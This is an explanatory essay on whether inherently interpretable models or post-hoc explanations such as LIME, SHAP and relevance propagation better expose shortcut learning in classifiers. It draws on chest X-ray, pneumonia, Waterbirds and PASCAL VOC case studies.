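# Do Inherently Interpretable Models Expose Spurious Correlations Better Than Post-Hoc Explanations?

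## What a shortcut is and what it means to expose one

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, such as thousands of chest X-rays marked "disease" or "no disease". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, but it does not specify which parts of the image are medically relevant. If some other feature accompanies the disease in the training images, such as a text tag that one hospital prints on its films, the model can use that feature to reach the right answers.

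Researchers look for such behaviour in two broad ways. They either build a model whose workings people can read directly, or train an opaque model and compute an explanation of it afterwards. Many expect the readable model to reveal a hidden dependence more reliably. Whether it does is hard to discuss without fixed terms. Delzer and Bender (2026) complain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that several research communities study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members.

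### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines shortcuts in terms of a task, a set of input features and a target to predict. Some of the features are relevant, meaning that a solution of the intended kind would use them. A correlation in the data between the target and any other feature is spurious, and it may vanish in data from elsewhere. A shortcut exists when a trained model bases its predictions on a spurious correlation. A model can ignore many of the spurious correlations in a dataset, so finding tags on the positive images does not show that the model relies on them.

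What counts as relevant depends on the task. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, both in photographs and in the world. The water is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat. Other spurious correlations come only from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird photograph happens to carry the same photographer's signature.

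Models take shortcuts partly because training rewards whatever predicts the label, and the spurious feature is often easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one. For example, a printed tag looks the same every time, unlike early pneumonia.

### Why ordinary testing misses them

Suppose a hospital's archive holds 1,000 X-rays of patients with a disease and 1,000 of patients without it. A small tag appears on 800 of the positive images and none of the negative ones. The rule "tag means disease" correctly classifies 800 positives and all 1,000 negatives, so it is 90% accurate without using any information from the lungs. Developers normally hold back a random part of the data for testing, but about 80% of the positives in that part would also have tags, so the rule would again be about 90% accurate. At a second hospital with the same mix of patients and no tags, the rule would label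 everyone healthy and be 50% accurate.

The model with the higher test score can even be the worse one. Suppose another model bases its predictions on the lungs and correctly classifies 85% of the sick and 85% of the healthy at either hospital. It scores lower than the tag rule on the first hospital's test set, so a developer who keeps the top scorer will discard the model that works. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, built training sets of this form to compare explanation methods on chest X-rays, varying the share of positives with a tag from none to all.

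In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the general problem with a small network they trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could solve this task by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would work equally well on any test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The experimenters found that the network had learned position only when they moved the objects and its accuracy fell to chance.

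Shortcuts similar to the tag have also appeared in real hospital data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images were positive for pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Their model reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gives 0.861. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), adds that the metal tokens marking left and right differed by site and made the hospital trivial to identify.

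Chest drains can be a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, because they are the usual treatment for it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in its test set. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Patients without a drain are untreated and most need a diagnosis. A radiologist found the pattern by reviewing the model's mistakes, without using an explanation method. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap on another large collection, an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

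The evidence is less clear for newer models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images and text. For pneumothorax they measured only a small gap, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, but they took the way confidence builds up in the network's later layers as a sign of a drain shortcut. Some readers may not want to rely on this interpretation, and the drain labels give them a reason, since three of the five images the team inspected by eye contained a drain but were labelled as having none.

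Even a large gap between subgroups only suggests that the model uses the drain, because patients with drains might have bigger collapses that are easier to see. To show that the model uses the drain, someone has to change only the drain in the image.

### The flip test

That is the idea of the flip test. The experimenter adds the suspected feature to an image, or removes it, and checks whether the prediction changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn it into a number they call the spurious score. For the tag, it is

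P( model predicts "disease" after the tag is added | image has no tag and model predicts "healthy" ).

They count a model as reliant on a signal when the score exceeds 0.85, and as normal when the score is below 0.1 for every signal and class they try. Sun and colleagues apply the test to each image and judge explanations only on images whose prediction flips.

The direction of the edit matters more than one might expect. Add to the two models above a mixed one, which answers "disease" whenever it finds a tag and otherwise reads the lungs with the same 85% accuracy:

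| Model | Accuracy with tags | Accuracy without tags | Flips when tag added | Flips when tag removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag rule | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Lung reader | 85% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed model | 91% | 85% | 100% | 15% |

Adding a tag always affects the mixed model's prediction, but removing one from a sick patient's image usually doesn't, because the model can reach the same prediction from the lungs. A study that only removed tags could therefore miss most of the model's reliance on them.

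The flip test has two further limits. It can only test features that someone has already thought of. Also, a flip proves that the model relies on a feature, but that reliance is not always a fault. A suppressor variable, for example, is a feature unrelated to the label that a model properly uses to cancel noise in another feature. An X-ray's exposure is unrelated to disease, but a model may use it to correct for differences in lung brightness, and changing the exposure alone could then flip a prediction. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether the feature belongs to the task.

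### Two families of explanation

For a suspect, people often turn to explanations. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure computes after training. The main kinds differ in what they would put in front of someone inspecting the tag rule:

- Gradient maps measure how much the prediction would shift if each pixel changed slightly. The result is an attribution map, a picture that assigns each pixel or region a share in the prediction, and one hopes to see the tagged corner light up.
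- LIME alters parts of one image many times, records the model's answers and fits a simple linear model to them. The weights of that small model are the explanation.
- SHAP also perturbs the input, and divides the prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds in combination with others.
- Concept tests such as TCAV measure how far predictions depend on a concept that the user defines. To test for tags, the user must already have thought of tags.
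- Training-example ranking orders the training images by their influence on one prediction. A run of tagged films at the top of the list would be the clue.

Most of these explanations are local, meaning that each explains a single prediction. A concept test is global because it describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, or at least over a whole class.

An inherently interpretable model is designed so that people can read all of its computation, or its final steps, as the explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no all-purpose definition is possible, but that such models usually have a constrained form. The simplest is a sparse linear model, which adds up few enough weighted features for a person to take in at once. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so the prediction is f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂)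 + …, and anyone can plot each curve to see what its feature contributes. Both work best on tables with meaningful columns. A linear model trained on a table of patient data would show a weight on the tag only if someone had recorded the tag as a column.

Images need other designs. A prototype network classifies an image by comparing its parts to stored examples from the training set, which a user can look at. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as an enlarged heart, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Its known weakness is leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the concepts' names mean. Other networks classify from their own attribution maps. Attri-Net, the interpretable model that Sun and colleagues tested, produces a map for each disease and feeds it to a simple logistic regression, so the user sees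 the same map that the final step uses.

Researchers disagree about which methods count as inherently interpretable. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call a method intrinsic if changing its readable components directly changes the output. They also allow for hybrids, in which extra information bypasses the readable components through a side channel, which makes them less transparent. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, point out that designers often constrain only part of a supposedly interpretable model and leave the rest opaque. Their example is attention, which computes a weighted sum of internal representations. The weights show which representations count, but an opaque network may already have mixed the input words together in those representations, so a high weight doesn't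 necessarily mean that the word in that position mattered.

The dispute is over faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A post-hoc method approximates that computation and may get it wrong. A partly readable model can show its last step exactly without showing how a tag in the corner of an image led to a high score for "enlarged heart".

### Four demands on an explanation

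Faithfulness alone does not settle whether an explanation exposes a shortcut. Exposure involves four demands, and a method can meet one and fail another.

The explanation has to mark a shortcut that the model uses. If the model uses the tag rule, an attribution map should put much of its weight on the tag, and a prototype network should include tagged corners among its prototypes.

An explanation should also leave the tag unmarked when the model ignores it. Pointing to a spurious feature that the model does not rely on is a false alarm, and false alarms are easy to produce. Rudin observes that saliency maps, a common kind of attribution map, tend to highlight edges, and a printed tag has many edges. A map that highlighted every tag would be correct for a model that relies on the tag, but it would wrongly suggest that a model that uses the lungs relies on the tag too.

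An experimenter who planted the tag can check both of these. The engineer who receives a finished model is worse off because she faces an unsuspected shortcut, one she has not been told about and is not looking for. She may not even open an image that contains it. Tags are on 40% of the archive, so ten random films will almost certainly include one. But if a shortcut feature appeared on only 1% of images, a random sample of fifty would miss it about 60% of the time. Local explanations of those fifty images could not highlight the feature if none of them contained it.

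Finally, a person has to notice the shortcut and recognize that it matters. A bright corner on a map does not help a reader who dismisses it as noise, or who sees the tag but assumes it is harmless. Adebayo and colleagues treat these demands separately. They use one measure for known spurious signals, another for unknown ones and a third for false alarms, and they also ran a study with 200 participants, only some of whom were told beforehand about possible spurious signals.

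### Exposing, avoiding and removing

A model can avoid a shortcut without exposing it. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have taken the position shortcut in the star and moon task. Its design prevents the shortcut but doesn't show the user that the data contain one.

Removing a shortcut is different from exposing one. Delzer and Bender compared methods for correcting models that had already learned a shortcut, and found that corrections based on explanations generally did better than the others. But several of the methods they tested need labels showing which training images contain the unwanted feature, so a person or another method has to identify that feature first.

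The distinction between avoiding a shortcut and exposing one affects what counts as evidence. If an interpretable model does well at the hospital without tags, it has probably avoided relying on the tag. That is good, but we still don't know whether the model would have revealed the shortcut if it had used it. A model that relies entirely on the tag has fully exposed its shortcut if a user can plainly see this without being prompted.

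## The case for models that are interpretable from the start

If a model consisted of the single line "tag means disease", anyone who read it would see its shortcut. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should build models that people can read like this whenever the stakes are high. Her 2019 essay in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which argues against explaining black boxes, is the standard statement of the case. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) later turned that case into a set of principles.

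Being able to read a model is most attractive where testing cannot reveal that it relies on a spurious feature. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers a spurious feature that accompanies the disease in every population anyone is able to test. A model that uses the disease and a model that uses the spurious feature then make identical predictions on all the available data, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Their predictions would differ only for a patient who has the disease without the feature or the feature without the disease, and such a patient may not appear until the model is in use. Someone who could read both models could tell them apart before then.

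### The argument and its premises

Rudin's central claim is blunt: "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation therefore departs from the model somewhere, and a shortcut may lie where it departs. A model whose explanation is its own computation has no such gap, so any feature it uses must appear. Applied to shortcuts, the argument needs five premises:

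1. A separate explanation of an opaque model differs from that model somewhere (definitional).
2. Shortcuts are liable to fall where the two differ (empirical).
3. In an inherently interpretable model the explanation is the computation, so every feature the model uses appears in it (definitional).
4. The feature appears in a form that people can recognise, and they do recognise it (empirical).
5. A sufficiently accurate interpretable model exists for the task (empirical).

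The claim that explanations must differ from the model is true by definition only when an explanation is a simpler approximation of the model's behaviour. A gradient map is not such an approximation, and it can be correct as a measurement yet tell the user very little. Rudin criticises these maps as incomplete, citing a photograph of a husky for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) adds that post-hoc explanations are often not unique, so different methods may give a user different accounts.

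A stand-in can also match a model's predictions while using the wrong features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a stand-in could raise a false alarm by using race to reproduce the scores, even if COMPAS depended on race only through those correlations. A stand-in could presumably also hide a shortcut, by attributing a prediction to the lungs when the model based it on the tag.

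How often this happens is an empirical question, and here the argument is weaker than it sounds. Rudin points out that an explanation which agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. But high agreement still gives some protection against common shortcuts, though almost none against rare ones. In the archive of 2,000 X-rays described above, 800 of the 1,000 positives have tags. Suppose a model follows the tag rule, and someone explains it as reading the lungs and being right about 85% of the patients in every group. This explanation would agree with the model on 680 tagged positives, 30 untagged positives and 850 negatives, or 78% of the archive, so it would fail a 90% agreement requirement. If a model instead reads the lungs on most images and follows a stray marker on 1% of them, an explanation that it reads the lungs can agree with it at least 99% of the time.

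Post-hoc explanations have also been good enough in some cases. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* describes networks that detected a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays by using differences between the sources of the images, and reports that saliency methods faithfully identified the features responsible. Rudin herself concedes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed that the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues was picking up the word "portable" printed on some X-rays. So her argument shows that a post-hoc explanation can miss a shortcut, but not that it usually will.

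The premise about interpretable models is better supported, at least for models that people can read in full. Rudin and colleagues note that nobody needs SHAP for a sparse decision tree, because the tree already shows which variables it uses and how. For tabular data, they generally prefer such fully interpretable models to partially interpretable ones. For images, they accept networks in which only some of the computation is readable, which gives less assurance that people can see what the model relies on.

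An interpretable model exposes only its own shortcuts, so it is of limited help if a hospital chooses a more accurate black box instead. Rudin thinks interpretability rarely requires giving up accuracy. Finite data usually permit many models of nearly equal accuracy, called the Rashomon set, and she argues that a large set probably contains a simple model. As evidence, she cites a three-rule model that matches the accuracy of COMPAS using only age, sex and prior offences, and a credit-scoring competition in which interpretable models did as well as black boxes.

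*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that an interpretable additive model performed slightly worse than a black box on the same task, with an AUC of 0.900 against 0.917. A predictor built from the black box's SHAP explanations reached 0.895, so the explanations held nearly as much predictive information as the additive model. However, these scores don't measure how easy the explanations are to read. The paper acknowledges that a method that spread the same information over forty features would score well but be useless to a practitioner.

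### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example in favour of interpretable models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features.

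Another team in the project used a system that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in slides on the study, adds that people with a history of asthma tend to seek care sooner. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their risk.

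This meets the definition of a shortcut, even though asthma is medically relevant, because the task was to estimate risk before deciding on treatment, and the link between asthma and survival came from the treatment. Ordinary testing could not have caught it, because the asthmatics in the test data had received intensive care too. As with the waterbirds, whether the pattern is a shortcut depends on the task. Caruana (2022) remarks that a model with this pattern is good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict patients' outcomes under the care they actually get, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

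The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern as the rule system. They could have repaired the networks, for instance by removing the asthma column or retraining without asthmatics, but they rejected them because they couldn't know what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was safe. The project used logistic regression instead, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but in a single weight that anyone could change.

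Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that was both readable and accurate. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and described each patient by 46 features such as age, heart rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. They fitted an additive model. If p is the probability of death, it has the form

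log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆).

The left side is the log odds of death, and β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. In logistic regression every f is a straight line, whereas this model fits the shape of each feature's curve to the data. The team also added ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, bringing the total to 56. A user can view the pair terms as heat maps.

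A reader can work out a prediction by adding the values from the curves to a baseline. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. On the temperature curve, a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1 point or more. Adding exactly 1 gives −1.2, a risk of about 23%. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average prediction.

The model had an AUC of 0.857 on patients held back for testing, slightly better than random forests (0.846), boosted trees (0.849) and logistic regression (0.843). Its asthma term was negative, so it repeated the earlier pattern of predicting lower risk for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues say this can be corrected by setting the term to zero or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

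They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, and they suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause. The 1990s project had missed both. Caruana's abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the rule system had not learned rules about chest pain or heart disease, though the neural network probably had.

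### How far the asthma case carries

The asthma case is good evidence that a readable model can expose an unsuspected shortcut. The researchers could go through the model's terms and notice one that made no sense, without knowing beforehand to look for asthma. A method that requires the user to name the feature first could not have done this.

Two things made the asthma rule much easier to catch, though. Asthma was a named column in the table, whereas the tag in the X-ray archive is only a patch of pixels, and the rule was absurd to anyone with medical knowledge. Other curves in the same model were harder to judge. The risk curve for age jumps at about 67 and again at about 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether the first jump reflected retirement and changes in insurance, or whether the second was a fault of the model. They warn that their curves describe correlations, and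 that some would change if the model were retrained with features added or removed. A plausible-looking shortcut could be visible on such a plot and still go unnoticed, and even reading a coefficient correctly takes some skill.

An additive model can also be too large to read in full. The same team built a second one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and more than 4,400 terms. The paper therefore shows only the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. These explanations are local, so whether a reader notices a spurious term depends on which patients they examine. The team suggests sorting the terms by importance, but the order depends on how importance is measured. A term that affects very few patients will rank low if the measure is its effect on overall AUC, but may rank high if the measure is its largest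 contribution for any single patient.

The missed chest-pain pattern points to another limit of the rule system. The system gave the researchers a useful warning about the data, and hence about the neural networks, but it could not reveal patterns that only the networks had learned.

Finally, the asthma case does not compare readable models with post-hoc methods. Asthma was a yes-or-no input, so anyone who suspected a problem with it could have run a flip test on the neural network. The readable models helped by prompting that suspicion. LIME and SHAP did not exist in the 1990s, so we can't tell from this case whether they would have prompted it too.

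### The claim carried over to images

Image models have no named input columns, so designers try to build the explanation into the network. Rudin's own example is the prototype network, which compares an image with stored image parts. She writes that these comparisons are "the actual computations of the model", but that does not establish that they show a user the shortcut. Before testing Attri-Net, Sun and colleagues wrote that an inherently interpretable classifier "should by definition reveal" its reliance on a spurious signal, but that they knew of no evidence that such models did this better than post-hoc methods.

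*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV, makes the claim for a design that adds masks to an ordinary convolutional network. Such a network processes an image in stages, each of which produces a coarser grid of features. At each of the later stages, a small extra network selects which cells of the grid to keep and sets the rest to zero. AIM then enlarges the coarser masked grids, adds them to the finer ones, and passes only the sum to the classifier.

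The masks learn from the image labels alone, so nobody has to outline the objects. On the harder datasets the designers add a penalty (r − τ)², where r is the share of cells that a mask keeps and τ is a target that falls from 100% to 35% or 25% during training. They conjecture that a network that must discard most of the picture will keep the features that generalise best. They describe the result as "what you see causes what you get", because the classifier receives only what the masks let through.

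Alshami and colleagues tested this on images with planted shortcuts. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water scenes. In training, the scene matches the type of bird in 95% or 100% of images, while the test set contains all four combinations equally. The measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the model handles worst, and a model that used only the background would score 0%. TravelingBirds has 200 species, each with its own type of scene in training and a random one in the test. The team also computed a localisation score, the share of an attribution map's total weight that falls on the bird. These are the results for one network, ConvNeXt-tiny, with accuracy first and localisation second, both in per cent:

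| Network | Waterbirds 100% | Waterbirds 95% | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIM | 39.6 / 57.2 | 81.6 / 68.3 | 59.5 / 74.4 |
| AIM, masks at two stages, τ = 25% | 74.0 / 58.0 | 92.7 / 75.0 | 77.4 / 85.0 |
| AIM, masks at two stages, τ = 35% | 78.1 / 68.5 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 71.0 / 77.7 |
| AIM, masks at three stages, τ = 35% | 77.1 / 57.2 | 90.7 / 63.0 | 71.5 / 72.6 |

The gains in accuracy are large. The gain in the first column is especially impressive because the background predicts the label perfectly in that training set, so relying on the bird fits the labels no better than relying on the background. AIM clearly helps a network avoid this shortcut.

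The localisation scores are less consistent. In the bottom row, accuracy rises on all three datasets, but the share of the map on the bird stays level on one and falls slightly on the other two. The score also comes from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that builds its map from the network's last feature grid, so part of the evidence for an inherently interpretable design relies on the kind of explanation it is supposed to replace. According to the supplement to *AIM*, the plain network's score on Waterbirds 95% drops from 68.3% with Grad-CAM to 46.2% and 31.3% with two alternative methods. AIM improved the score with both alternatives as well.

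Even when the mask covers only the bird, the water may have influenced the prediction. As with attention weights, earlier layers have already mixed the inputs, so a cell over the bird's breast can carry information about the water around it. The small network that produces the mask also takes in an average over the whole image, so the background can influence which cells it keeps. The design guarantees only that the discarded cells add nothing to the final sum.

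The main limitation of these experiments is that they don't test whether a user could tell from the masks when an AIM network relies on the background. They show only that AIM networks rely on it less. In a user study, participants preferred AIM's attribution maps to the plain network's in 70.7% of cases, but this doesn't show that they could use the maps to find faults. A test of exposure would start with an AIM network that had learned to use the water, and ask whether people who didn't know about the planted shortcut could find it from the masks. The paper exposes a shortcut most clearly in its images of the ordinary network, where Grad-CAM, applied after training, puts much of its weight on the background.

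## The case for explaining a trained model afterwards

In the *AIM* experiments, Grad-CAM pointed to the ordinary network's reliance on the background without requiring anyone to rebuild the network. Defenders of post-hoc explanation value this most, because it lets them examine the model that people will use. Suppose a hospital buys an X-ray classifier, and its engineers train a readable model on their own archive. If the readable model ignores the tag, the engineers have learned something about the archive but very little about the classifier. The two models may have learned different shortcuts, or only one may have learned any.

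Engineers can also run several post-hoc methods on one model. Gradient maps require access to the network's internals, but LIME and SHAP need only its outputs, so they work even if a vendor keeps the design secret.

Rudin would answer that the hospital should use the readable model from the start, so that there is no second model to worry about. That is a fair reply if a readable model is accurate enough and the hospital is free to choose it. If the opaque model stays in use, someone still has to inspect it, and post-hoc methods have had some success at this. For example, SHAP did well when Sun and colleagues compared methods on chest X-rays.

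### Wolves in the snow

The most familiar example is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people would notice. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

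Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
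|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experimenters planted this shortcut, so LIME did not discover it. The study shows that explanations can help people recognise a shortcut, but the evidence is a little weaker than the table suggests. Nearly half the students named snow before seeing any explanation, and no comparison group looked at the images a second time without explanations. The study also had no classifier that ignored snow, so it could not measure false alarms.

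Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is more like the hospital archive example, where the worse model had the higher test score. The task was to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, in a collection where headers and authors' names reveal the answer. One classifier learned from the raw posts and another from a version with many of these clues removed. The classifier trained on raw posts scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on religious and atheist web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%).

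Online recruits who were not machine-learning experts then saw explanations of both classifiers and chose the one they expected to work better in the real world. They chose well, although test accuracy alone would have favoured the wrong classifier. They did better still when an algorithm selected documents whose explanations covered as many important words as possible, instead of picking them at random. Careful selection could also help people notice rare shortcuts.

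The team also tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. These small models used at most ten words to classify any book or DVD review, and LIME recovered over 90% of the words that mattered. This partly answers Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, because an explanation can be wrong somewhere and still name nearly every feature the model uses. But the test used words, which are ready-made features in a way that pixels are not.

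### Relevance propagation and the horse tag

Nobody planted the shortcut in the other well-known example. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching people's reactions. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides a model's output score among the pixels of the image:

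1. Run the image through the network and record each neuron's activation and the score for the class, such as "horse".
2. Divide that score among the neurons that feed the output, in proportion to what each contributed.
3. Divide each neuron's share among its own inputs in the same way, and continue back to the pixels.

If z_ij is what neuron i contributes to neuron j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance of neuron j, then neuron i receives

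R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) R_j,

where k runs over all the inputs of neuron j.

Suppose an X-ray model gives "disease" a score of 2, with 1.5 coming from neuron A and 0.5 from neuron B. If the tag supplies 80% of the input to A and 20% of the input to B, the tag's share of the score is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3. The lungs supply the rest of the input, so their share is 0.7. The shares always add up to the original score, but the values in a gradient map generally do not.

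However, a fixed total does not determine the right way to divide it. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 2. The rule above assigns them 3 and −1. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant that gives extra weight to positive contributions. At its extreme, this variant would assign 2 and 0. Both divisions add up to 2, but only the first marks the second input as evidence against the class. The map therefore depends partly on which rule the user picks.

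One classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of small image patches. On some horse pictures, its relevance was concentrated on a small tag in the lower left corner that gave the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in the almost ten years the benchmark had been in use.

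The team then edited the images to run a flip test in both directions. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The maps had suggested that the model relied on the tag, and the edits confirmed it, although the watermark finding was challenged in 2026.

This study also provides good evidence that a replacement model may have a different shortcut. A deep network fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC images assigned most relevance to the horse and rider, and its predictions hardly changed without the tag. But it used padding at the edges of images to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

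Neither model was inherently interpretable, so the result applies to replacing models in general. The same limit applied to the readable rules in the pneumonia project, which could not show that the neural networks were free of spurious correlations.

### Sorting many maps at once

The researchers had missed the aeroplane padding when they went through the maps by hand. They found it with spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps for a whole class into groups, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of hundreds of maps. It works as follows:

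1. Compute a relevance map for every image in the class and shrink the maps to one size.
2. Measure how similar the maps are. Delzer and Bender give the example s_ij = exp( −‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ² ), where h_i and h_j are two maps written as lists of numbers and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. Treat the maps as points joined by links of strength s_ij, and compute the eigenvalues of the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S. Here I is the identity matrix, S holds the similarities, and D is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each map's similarities.
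4. Look for a run of small eigenvalues followed by a jump, group the maps with the corresponding eigenvectors, and inspect the groups.

The number of eigenvalues at or near zero indicates how many groups there are. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. In practice, weak links between groups make those four small rather than zero.

The analysis found four groups of horse images for the Fisher vector classifier. In one group the relevance fell on the horse and rider, and in another it fell on hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two it centred on the source tag, with portrait images in one group and landscape images in the other. A group of maps that all highlight the tag in the same corner is harder to dismiss than a single map.

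Anders and colleagues extended the analysis to ImageNet, a collection of millions of images. They argue that existing methods could not handle this, because there are too many local explanations for a person to read and concept tests can only check a feature that someone already suspects. They therefore use clustering to find a suspected feature and a concept test to check it. For the test, they train a linear classifier to separate the network's internal representations of images with the feature from those without it. This gives a direction in the network's internal space, and they measure how sensitive the predictions are to movement along it. They also applied their methods to photographs of faces and images of skin lesions.

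They also point out that natural shortcuts almost always appear alongside real signs of the class, so they tend to influence a model less than a trigger that an attacker plants to override everything else, and they are harder to detect. Success with a strong planted shortcut may therefore overstate how well a method would do in practice. They cite work showing that someone can alter a model so that its maps become arbitrary while its predictions stay the same, which should worry a hospital that relies on maps to check a vendor's classifier.

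### From single maps to audits

Two methods from 2025 also combine many maps, but use them to measure the whole model. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) criticize spectral relevance analysis for grouping maps by the position of their bright areas. A watermark whose position varied between images would end up in several groups, as the horse tag did.

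Their alternative, Segment Attribution Tables, groups attributions by named image part. A separate model outlines these parts in each image, such as the eyes, the mane or a watermark. The method averages the attribution over each part's pixels, takes the absolute value and ranks the parts. It then averages these results by name over many images to produce one table, in which a watermark has a single entry wherever it appears in the images.

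Hinns and Martens tested the tables on networks trained to distinguish horses from zebras, after adding a watermark to a random corner of some zebra training images. The watermark stood out clearly in the tables once 15% of the zebra images had one. Test accuracy with and without watermarks barely differed until the share passed 25%, when the gap was still only 3.6 percentage points. The gap eventually reached 50 points, when the network relied on the watermark alone.

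They conclude that the tables can reveal a shortcut before accuracy does. The accuracy test was poorly suited to checking whether the signal at 15% was a false alarm. Only the zebras in the test seem to have had watermarks, since a network that used nothing but the watermark scored 100%. If a network already recognises a zebra by its stripes, adding a watermark cannot make its answer more correct. Adding watermarks to horses would have been a more sensitive test, for the same reason that adding tags exposed the mixed X-ray model much better than removing them did.

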